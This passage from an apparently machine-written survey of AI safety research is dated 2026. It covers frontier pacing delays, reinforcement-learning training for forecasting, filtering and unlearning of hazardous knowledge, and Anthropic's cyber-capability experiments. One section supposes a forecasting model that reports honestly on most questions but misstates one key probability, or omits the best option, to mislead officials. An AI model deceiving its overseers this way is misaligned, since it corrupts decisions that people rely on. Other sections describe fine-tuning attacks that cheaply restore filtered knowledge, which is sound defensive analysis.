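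The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated the effects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median delays, which are very uncertain:

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

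The estimate for the longer period is based on the generous assumption that the period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A company that decides for itself which models "advance the frontier" might apply the period to fewer models. Lifland welcomes the trial partly as practice, but wants a longer wait. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland expects this to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime.

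In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that 14 extra days per model generation is absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations remain before Anthropic can no longer control its models, which gives 84 extra days in all. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do.

The exemption for safety work is harder to fix than the 14-day length. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, complains that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research rather than capability research. Work on reward hacking can be both. A programming model that stops exploiting flaws in its tests is better aligned, and it also writes more useful programs. During the 14 days, Anthropic could legitimately use its newest model to find a training method that prevents this exploitation,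 and the method would also make later models more capable.

Outside evaluators working inside the company could check some of these decisions. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR and two other organisations what it calls "employee-like access". But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because the companies want to protect intellectual property (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). To enforce the exemption, an evaluator would need to see what staff asked the new model to do and where the results went.

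Two weeks is enough time for some useful safety work. The Anthropic agents needed at most 48 hours for each failure, and Sonnet's work on the early Opus model took about 60 hours. Research on questions without a benchmark is less likely to benefit, since six days of work by the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study produced two rejected papers. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow time for slower experiments and for people to check the arguments based on them. It would also require the agency to decide which experiments count as safety work at every frontier company.

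## Training for forecasting and decision support

Developers can score a forecast automatically once the outcome is known, unlike a conceptual argument about alignment. They can therefore train models to forecast with much the same method they use for mathematics, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). However, the outcome may take months to arrive, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was sensible. Developers avoid the wait by asking about recent events whose outcomes the model can't already know.

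### From old news to a reward

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) made 8,041 yes-or-no questions from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. One question asked whether the Trump administration would announce before 1 March 2026 that it was suspending or ending its 50 per cent tariffs on Indian imports. The model saw only articles published by 15 January, and a separate system determined the answer from later articles. The model wrote eight forecasts for each question, and training made the better-scoring forecasts more likely.

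The usual reward is minus the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If the true chance is *q* and the model reports *p*, the average score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The second term is zero only when the model reports the true chance. For an event with a true chance of 0.7:

| Report | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average |
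|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Squaring the gap between the forecast and the outcome makes the score proper. If the score were the unsquared gap, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7, but only 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

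Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm described earlier for mathematics, can undermine this incentive. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and half the forecasts in a group are 0.7 and half are 0.8. If the event happens, 0.8 scores better by 0.05, and if it doesn't, 0.7 scores better by 0.15, so 0.7 scores better on average. But standard GRPO divides the rewards by their spread within the group, which makes both gaps the same size. Training then pushes equally hard each time, towards 0.8 in 70 per cent of cases and towards 0.7 in only 30 per cent, so the model becomes overconfident. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this and reports that the division made the model's probabilities too extreme, while it picked the right outcome about as often. Both teams leave the division out.

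Turtel and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and its Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.186 to 0.165 on 965 new questions. Always forecasting 28.5 per cent, the share of these questions that resolved "yes", would have scored 0.204. Training therefore roughly doubled the model's lead over that constant forecast.

AlphaBet also trains the model to search for evidence. The model forecast each of 1,028 events on several dates, searching only the news available by then, and received a separate reward for each forecast. Ye and colleagues add up the squared errors over all possible answers, so their scores are higher, though lower is still better. Their model, GLM-4.5-Air, improved from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.624 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same tools. When they gave the trained and untrained versions the same articles, the trained version did better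 by about 0.06. Using the articles the trained version had found itself improved the score by only another 0.014. Most of the gain therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities.

### Where the training goes wrong

A model that already knows the outcome learns to remember instead of predict. The answer can leak through pretraining data or a web page updated after the event. Even the choice of question can give it away, since a question about an obscure minister's resignation may exist only because the minister resigned. To limit such leaks, Ye and colleagues used events from after their model's release, and Turtel and colleagues wrote each question from what people knew at the cutoff date. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) also warns that after enough repeated training, forecasts can drift towards 0 or 100 per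 cent, probably because the model has stopped researching properly.

Guarding against leaks also limits the forecast horizon of the training questions. In December 2026, a model whose knowledge ends in January 2026 can train only on questions with horizons of up to eleven months. An older model could use longer horizons, but it would be weaker. Turtel and colleagues' study used horizons of only 7 to 90 days. Training on several dates per event helped Ye and colleagues' model most with forecasts made more than two weeks in advance, but we can't infer from this how well it would forecast the next decade.

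*FutureWorld* (2026) rules out leaked answers by training on live questions and rewarding the model once they resolve. This suits questions that resolve within days, and the model improved over eight days of training. The rewards are still noisy. In the example above, a forecaster who says 0.8 will score better on 70 per cent of questions than one who honestly says 0.7. It takes about 340 such questions for the honest forecaster's expected lead to reach twice its standard error. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), such rewards also give little guidance about which search or step of reasoning helped, and may teach a model to rationalise outcomes or simply repeat base rates.

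Some forecasts change what they predict. If a health ministry hears that a vaccine shortage is 70 per cent likely and orders more vaccine, the shortage may never come, and the forecaster gets a poor Brier score of 0.49 even though the warning was useful. A published forecast of a bank run might instead help to cause one. A model trained on published forecasts like this could learn to make alarming predictions because they help to make themselves come true. Training on questions about past events avoids the problem because nobody acted on the model's answers. Once people rely on a model, its developer can keep the forecasts used for training sealed until the event, or ask the model what will happen if the ministry does nothing.

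### How AI forecasters compare with people

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. Some of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A test of the difference between the superforecasters and the best of these systems, built by Cassi AI, gave a p-value of 0.41, which doesn't establish that the two are equally accurate. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which often call for judgement about one-off events.

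The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has used a statistical extrapolation since then. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a human baseline that doesn't change. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own company, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes the weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Another problem is that entrants receive the current market price on the market questions and can do well by staying close to it. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that neither the superforecasters nor any of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August reliably beat that price.

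Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which people and bots answer the same new questions. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, then compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. In spring 2026 they shared 99 questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the series so far, in which a negative score means that the professionals did better:

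| Tournament | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from zero. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer, ahead of every bot. These comparisons are better evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench because the people and bots forecast at the same time.

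An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only four months. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimated that it took him under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars, yet it beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

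### Special training or stronger models

Deliberate effort by developers brings forecasting forward only if it achieves something that general progress would not have delivered just as soon. Most of the tournament gains came from general progress, according to the British startup Mantic in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published in March 2026. Mantic's system beat most professional forecasters in an autumn 2025 tournament without any special training of the model. When Metaculus compared 33 features of bots in its spring tournament, using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest correlation with success, at 0.42. With so many features and only about 40 bots, that correlation could still be due to chance.

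Forecasting performance also depends on the scaffold, a program that directs a model's searches, divides the question into parts and combines several forecasts. Metaculus enters simple bots of its own, which give a frontier model a fixed prompt and some news. One won in early 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026, which suggests good scaffolds are adding more than they used to. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, puts ordinary frontier models about six months behind the specialised systems.

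Training on outcomes has mostly helped smaller models catch up with frontier models. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions and raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. On this scale, always answering 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Without Mantic's research and tools, training added only 3 points instead of 7. A year earlier, *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* reported that a model with 14 billion parameters could match or beat OpenAI's much more capable o1. These experiments don't show how much the same training would improve a frontier model. Mantic lists training larger models as future work.

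Deliberate work can therefore probably bring forecasting skill forward by months rather than years. The results are more encouraging for anyone who wants a model that forecasts as well as a frontier system but is weaker at most other things. A government could use such a model, provided that the developer checks how the forecasting training affected its other skills.

### Help with decisions

Officials usually need more than a probability, and may want to know why their advisers disagree. Suppose one adviser thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that hospitals will run out of beds this winter, and another thinks 20. Prompted by a model, both estimate the chance with and without a new flu strain, and both give 70 per cent with it and 10 per cent without. These estimates imply that the first adviser thinks the strain is about 83 per cent likely to spread, and the second about 17 per cent. The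 crux of their disagreement is whether the strain will spread, so they should look for evidence about that instead of arguing about beds.

A model can also check an argument by writing out what has to be true for its conclusion to hold. If a plan needs five independent steps that each have an 80 per cent chance of success, it will succeed only about a third of the time. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a system from the company FutureSearch took five minutes to give a 7 per cent chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It also listed the obstacles, including the number of viruses and people's reluctance to use daily sprays, so a reader could dispute each one. Developers can reward some of this reasoning before the outcome is known, for instance by checking that the chances a model gives to all possible outcomes add up to 100 per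 cent, although consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

Comparing policies requires conditional forecasts, such as the number of deaths if the government buys extra vaccine and the number if it doesn't. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's November article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there think the systems have improved but still trail top superforecasters.

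Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Governments buy extra vaccine when they expect a bad epidemic, so deaths may be higher in the years when they buy it, even though the vaccine saves lives. A model can try to separate causation from correlation by making separate forecasts for different epidemic severities and other circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel to forecast but feasible for a model. The institute is testing this approach in Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one decision changed. The game is much simpler than the world a ministry deals with, so success there would be only preliminary evidence.

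### Whether better forecasts would protect people

AI forecasting could help protect people by providing cheap, early warning. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price and speed, a health ministry could ask about a hundred possible shortages and update the answers every morning.

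The same service also helps speculators and hostile governments. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of the startup Preseen says that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers, and he worries that Russia or China may have better systems. One reason to favour public forecasts of public dangers over a general race to build the best forecaster is that a shortage warning is most useful when every hospital has it, whereas a trader profits from a forecast only while others lack it. An attacker could still ask a private system which plan is most likely to succeed, but forecasting alone doesn't supply the means to carry out the plan, which makes it less worrying than laboratory advice.

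Decision-makers may ignore the forecasts. If a hospital can spend £1 million on preparations that would prevent a £5 million loss in a shortage, it should prepare whenever the chance of a shortage exceeds 20 per cent. Correcting a forecast from 15 to 25 per cent should therefore change the hospital's decision, but correcting one from 40 to 50 per cent should not. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with Preseen, suggests that working out how to use forecasts may be harder than making them accurate. An institution could commit in advance to reviewing its plans when a forecast crosses a stated threshold.

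Astral Codex Ten expects people in AI safety to be much easier to persuade than politicians. Unfortunately, forecasters, both human and AI, have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and in September OpenAI announced its result on one of those problems, Navier–Stokes. One miss proves little, but repeated underestimates are a reason for AI companies not to rely on AI forecasters when planning for their next models.

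A trusted adviser can also mislead, and a good forecasting record is weak protection against this. Suppose a model forecasts honestly on 999 questions, but on one important question it reports 0.5 when its actual estimate is 0.3. This worsens its expected Brier score on that question by 0.04, and its mean score over all 1,000 questions by 0.00004, which nobody would notice. The model could also report every probability honestly but leave the best policy off the list of options, which takes no unusual skill at persuasion.

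As with reviewers of alignment research, a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. In the Thinking Machines experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that combining them helped little, while the specially trained model's forecasts differed in ways that made it more useful to include. An official could compare models with different training, have people check the evidence behind the few forecasts that would change a decision, and have someone other than the model list the options. Even if a model predicts next month's news well, its advice about the next twenty years has no track record, so officials should treat that advice as an argument to examine.

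## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Training a model to forecast or prove theorems does not remove its knowledge of pathogens, and because of the general capability factor, that knowledge usually grows as the model improves. A developer who wants it to grow more slowly than the model's other abilities has to target it directly. The most straightforward method is data filtering, which removes the relevant text from the corpus before or during pretraining. Filtering works well on specialised facts, at least in the fairly small models that researchers have tested, but it protects much less once someone fine-tunes the model on the missing material or pastes it into the prompt.

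### How a filter chooses what to remove

A pretraining corpus contains at least hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, and having a large model judge every one would take a lot of computation. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter that needs less. The first stage uses a blocklist of technical terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the corpus without further checks. For the rest, a classifier can estimate how likely each document is to be hazardous, and the developer discards those that score above a chosen threshold. The classifier is a small language model fine-tuned on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, and running it took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the main model.

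A developer can also filter individual tokens. Removal replaces each hazardous token with a placeholder, while loss masking leaves the token in the text but doesn't train the model to predict it. With loss masking, the surrounding sentence still makes sense, but the model may learn something about the hazardous words from their context.

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when hazardous documents are rare. Suppose 1,000 documents in a million are hazardous, and the classifier catches 95 per cent of them (its recall) but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). It would flag 950 hazardous documents and 49,950 harmless ones.

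| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |
| Kept | 50 | 949,050 | 949,100 |

Because of the base-rate problem, fewer than 2 per cent of the removed documents are hazardous. Raising the threshold would keep more harmless documents, but more than 50 hazardous ones would then get through.

A blocklist helps by deciding most of the easy cases before the classifier runs. If it sends 98 per cent of the hazardous documents and 8 per cent of the harmless ones to the same classifier, the filter removes 931 hazardous documents and about 4,000 harmless ones. The second figure is optimistic, because the harmless documents that reach the classifier are the ones that look most like hazardous ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* has 98 per cent recall but that only 44 per cent of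 what it flags is hazardous.

Filtering a subject out of the training data also weakens a model's knowledge of other subjects, mostly neighbouring ones. Researchers often measure this harm by the loss, which is the model's error in predicting text. In *DETER*, filtering medical documents out of the corpus of a one-billion-parameter model raised its loss by 1.27 on answers to medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions and only 0.03 on general questions. A developer who filters out virology should therefore expect the model to lose some knowledge of ordinary biology as well.

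### The *Deep Ignorance* models

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text each, varying only the filtering. Their strongest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the blocklist caught, about 8 per cent of the main corpus. To keep the amount of training equal, they trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text twice.

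O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions, instead of testing for the ability to make a weapon. Experts wrote the questions as a proxy because the answers are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous knowledge. The unfiltered model got about half the questions right, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. However, always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent, so the ordinary score is a poor measure of knowledge. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, they also had the model rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Those models' scores on general tests of reading, common sense and 53 exam subjects outside biology did not noticeably fall.

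O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text that the filter had removed, for 10,000 steps (305 million tokens). Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The team concludes that its models resist attacks up to this length. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, instead take the same result to show how much training restores the lost performance, and estimate that one such run costs about $50. Even on O'Brien and colleagues' reading the barrier is low, as they more or less concede when they point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps can run a few thousand more.

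A lack of data may be a greater obstacle for an attacker. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. That difficulty would stop a lone novice more often than a well-funded laboratory. It is also less of an obstacle when the missing data are public. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of words. Fine-tuning on the withheld sequences, most of which anyone can download, restored the performance of their largest model for at most about $80.

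Filtering failed when O'Brien and colleagues put the information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions that could each be answered from the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models lacked the knowledge to answer on their own but did well when given the abstract, because filtering had removed facts without removing the ability to read. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a harmful subject, prevented the models from using the abstracts. Combining it with filtering also made the models harder to attack in several other ways, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

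O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information about the filtered subject, which often raised their scores on the proxy questions. They suspect that even invented biology familiarised the models with the vocabulary, which made the answers easier to guess.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Discarding a whole document because of one hazardous paragraph also loses the harmless text around it. Rathi and Radford tested whether a developer could lose less by filtering individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous skills, so the researchers used medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject that the models should keep.

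Labelling the tokens is the difficult part, because "virus" may refer to an infection or a computer program. Rathi and Radford used a tool that breaks an existing language model's internal activity into recognisable features, and picked out about 600 that respond to medical text. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. The label could then spread to neighbouring tokens, so that all three words in "insert the catheter" count as medical. They used these labels to train a much smaller classifier, which was practical to run on the whole corpus.

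Rathi and Radford filtered between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens from the training data of models with 521 million parameters. When token filtering and document filtering reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, token filtering always did less damage to knowledge of biology. The largest token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and their answers to patients' questions were often nonsense, including one that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

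A model can be taught to refuse questions about a subject filtered from its training data, even though it might be expnot to recognise them, but the result depends on how the data was filtered. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer all others. The model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and didn't refuse noticeably more of the rest. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that the token-filtered model only had to separate words it had trained on from words it hadn't, which is easy. The same explanation implies that such a model is poor at telling one filtered topic from another, so a developer could make it refuse everything medical but would struggle to make it refuse questions on infectious disease while answering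 those on neurology.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) takes the opposite approach to refusals by keeping the hazardous sentences and putting a special marker before each one during further pretraining, so that the model learns the material along with a sign that it is dangerous. This preserves knowledge that legitimate scientists need. But it changes what the model tends to do and leaves the capability in place, so it is less useful to a developer who plans to publish the weights.

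### What a slowdown of 7,000 times means

Rathi and Radford found that token filtering slowed their largest model's learning of medicine by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. To calculate this, they measured the filtered model's loss on medical text and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. If the token-filtered model took 7,000 hours to train, an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well after about one hour of training on the same hardware.

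Such ratios make differences in loss look large, because loss falls slowly as computation increases. If each tenfold increase in computation lowered the loss by 10 per cent, a slowdown of 7,000 times would correspond to a loss 50 per cent higher, and a slowdown of 30 times to one 17 per cent higher. Both differences are real, but the first doesn't mean the model is 7,000 times worse at medicine.

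The figure also depends on an extrapolation. Rathi and Radford increased the data in proportion to the size of the model, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. One seven-thousandth of the computation for a model with 1.8 billion parameters would therefore suit a model with about 21 million, but the smallest model in their series had 61 million. For document filtering, the equivalent is an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters, which is well inside the range they tested.

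The slowdown also doesn't measure how hard it is for an attacker to restore the knowledge. It describes learning medicine from the text that remains after filtering, but an attacker can supply medical text. *DETER* includes a separate test of this with a one-billion-parameter model. After document filtering, training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the length of a short novel, was enough to bring the loss on such papers down to that of an unfiltered model. After token filtering, it took about 230,000 tokens. Some of that training may only have taught the model what a medical paper looks like, since predicting its text is easier than answering clinical questions. Still, the gap between the two methods was much smaller than the gap between their slowdowns, which were 30-fold for document filtering and 7,000-fold for token filtering.

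*DETER* makes recovery harder by training the model to be worse at predicting the removed medical documents. It takes one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. At one billion parameters, an attacker then needed about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as after filtering alone, and general performance barely fell. However, 2.1 million tokens of medical text are still easy to find.

Nobody knows whether these results hold for frontier models, but the trend so far is favourable. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as model size grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same in protein models of up to 3 billion. One reason may be that small models mostly learn the general patterns of language, which filtering leaves in the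 data, while larger ones learn more of the specialised facts that it removes.

Frontier models are much larger, however, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few hazardous documents a filter misses. The number missed grows with the corpus, so a filter that misses 50 in a million documents would miss 50,000 in a billion. Shilov and colleagues point to research on data poisoning, in which attackers plant malicious documents in a corpus. In that research, the number of documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew, so larger models may need more accurate filters to keep the same protection.

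Medicine may also be an imperfect stand-in for weapons knowledge, because it is a broad subject with a distinctive vocabulary and plenty of labelled examples, while hazardous biology is rarer and harder to tell apart from useful research. Rathi and Radford found that even slightly noisier labels made filtering much less effective.

### Removing knowledge later, or confining it from the start

Unlearning would take less compute than filtering if it worked, because a developer could apply it to a finished model without repeating pretraining. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that its internal activity on hazardous text moves towards a random pattern, while its activity on other text stays the same. The model then performs badly on the hazardous subject, often worse than a filtered model does.

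Shilov and colleagues measured how quickly fine-tuning restores knowledge that has been removed from a model. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and used RMU to remove its knowledge of biology. That knowledge returned to its original level after 13 million tokens of biology text, whereas a model that had never trained on the biology articles needed 85 million to reach the same level.

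Knowledge often returns because unlearning mostly changes how the model uses what it has stored. Pretraining spreads a subject over many weights that also serve other subjects, so a short round of further training can't find and erase all of it without wrecking the rest. Later training only has to reconnect what remains. O'Brien and colleagues saw this with circuit breaking, which similarly tries to block access to knowledge. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo it. General articles could hardly have taught the model specialised virology, so the knowledge must still have been there. Fine-tuning on the same articles did not give the filtered models this knowledge.

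Gradient routing tries to avoid the problem by confining the knowledge from the start to a part of the network that the developer can later delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the method and tested it on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, directing just 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small group of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 0.182 on hazardous biology and by 0.032 on general web text, even after some retraining on virology.

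Gradient routing is most attractive when labels are unreliable. Once the part of the model designated for virology specialises in it, that part also responds most strongly to unlabelled virology text, and so takes up much of what the model learns from it. Roland and colleagues tested this by removing half the labels from a corpus with four sensitive subjects. With ordinary filtering, the model learned those subjects as well as an unfiltered model does 85 per cent of the way through training. With GRAM, their version of gradient routing, it learned them only as well as an unfiltered model does 60 per cent of the way through. This is a clear improvement, but the model still learned a lot about the sensitive subjects.

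GRAM also gives each subject its own removable module, so one training run can produce many capability profiles. With four modules, a developer can choose among 16 combinations, for instance keeping virology on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else. Filtering would need a separate pretraining run for each combination. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary and says the company has not used GRAM in any of its production models. Roland and colleagues don't yet know whether post-training would erode the separation between the modules.

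### Facts a model can find and skills that no document holds

All these methods require developers to identify the text they want to target, so they suit facts found in relatively few documents, such as the details of a laboratory technique. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why filtering works for virology but has not reliably prevented toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, neither of which depends on precise knowledge.

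General reasoning is even harder to separate. Even if a developer deleted every handbook on negotiation, the model would still learn to persuade from novels, advertisements and arguments. Planning a long task draws on nearly everything in the corpus. Finding flaws in software mostly requires understanding programs, so a filter strict enough to prevent it would also ruin the model's ability to program. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. A developer can instead leave tasks that practise such skills out of post-training, as Anthropic did with cyber tasks.

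A capable model can also look up what its training left out. A medical model whose training data omitted a drug can still read the drug's leaflet and calculate a child's dose from the child's weight. O'Brien and colleagues argue that search adds little danger if the user could have found the same page alone. That is true of a single fact, but less so when the model finds twenty papers, explains the jargon and identifies which papers contradict each other.

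This dependence on outside information helps if the developer runs the model on its own machines, because a model that has to search for a fact, or reason towards it at length, leaves more text for a monitoring system to examine than one that answers from memory. Rathi and Radford expect this to make classifiers harder to fool. A reply in the online discussion of Roland and colleagues' work adds that making a model work through a large amount of virology in its prompt costs an attacker more than using one already trained on it. Neither obstacle is likely to hold up once the weights are public, since nobody is monitoring the model's use and computing power keeps getting cheaper.

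Models can recover some of the missing knowledge from permitted data. Maiwald and colleagues took a protein model that had trained on no viral proteins and fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral ones. Its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63 per cent of the gap that filtering had created, although an unfiltered model with the same extra training stayed ahead. On viral tests that shared nothing with the new data, the fine-tuning closed only 33 per cent of the gap. The principles that govern mutations in other organisms partly apply to viruses, and filtering out viral data cannot remove them. A developer who wants to know what a filtered model can do should therefore test it after further training on related but permitted subjects, and with access to a search engine and the relevant papers.

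## Leaving a skill out of later training: Anthropic's cyber experiments

Filtering can't easily remove a model's skill at attacking software. Anthropic has tried to hold this skill back by changing what its models practise later in training. It tried to reduce the cyber capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, and then left cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. By July, Opus 5 was about as good at finding software flaws as Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable model, but much less reliable at turning them into working attacks. It still produced working attacks far more often than Opus 4.8. Leaving out cyber tasks didn't stop the skill from growing, and it is hard to tell how much it slowed the growth.

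### Opus 4.7: a reduction of unknown size

About a week before Opus 4.7 came out, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it gave only to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic then said that while training Opus 4.7 it had experimented with reducing such capabilities more than others, but it didn't explain how. Rory Bathgate, whose article *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’* quotes the announcement in its title, could not remember another developer trying to weaken one of its own frontier models.

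Opus 4.7 was clearly better at programming than Opus 4.6. Its score on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark was 64.3 per cent, up from 53.4 for Opus 4.6, while Mythos Preview scored 77.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. The cyber results, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, were mixed. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce a known flaw from a general description, Opus 4.7 scored 73 per cent, Opus 4.6 scored 74 and Mythos Preview 83. But Opus 4.7 made partial progress towards exploiting the Firefox browser in 45.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 22.8 per cent for Opus 4.6. (Anthropic later gave a figure of 35.2 per cent for Opus 4.7, which would still be a clear rise.) Both models produced a working exploit in only about 1 per cent of attempts.

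In programming, Opus 4.7 closed 45 per cent of the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If it had closed the same share of the gap on CyberGym, it would have scored about 78 per cent, roughly five points more than it did. The experiment may explain the difference, but the two skills don't necessarily improve at the same rate, and the Firefox result is evidence against this explanation. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way but without the reduction, and these figures include no such version.

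Blocking requests had a much larger effect on what users could do, although it didn't reduce the model's underlying capability. Opus 4.7's CyberGym score fell from 73.1 to 7.1 per cent when Anthropic switched on its safeguards.

### Opus 4.8: an early sign of a gap

Anthropic left cyber tasks out of the next model's training altogether. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes the company as saying it "intentionally avoided" training Opus 5 on them, as it had with Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's scores therefore give some idea of how much cyber skill improves without training on such tasks.

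The table compares Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. The first row is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, calculated here from 11 tests. The last column gives the share of the gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview that Opus 4.8 closed.

| Measure | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability index | 154.1 | 155.5 | 158.3 | 33% |
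| CyberGym, flaws reproduced | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% | 57% |
| Firefox, at least partial progress | 35.2% | 68.8% | 86.8% | 65% |
| ExploitBench, average points out of 16 | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 | 29% |
| Firefox, working exploits | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% | 11% |

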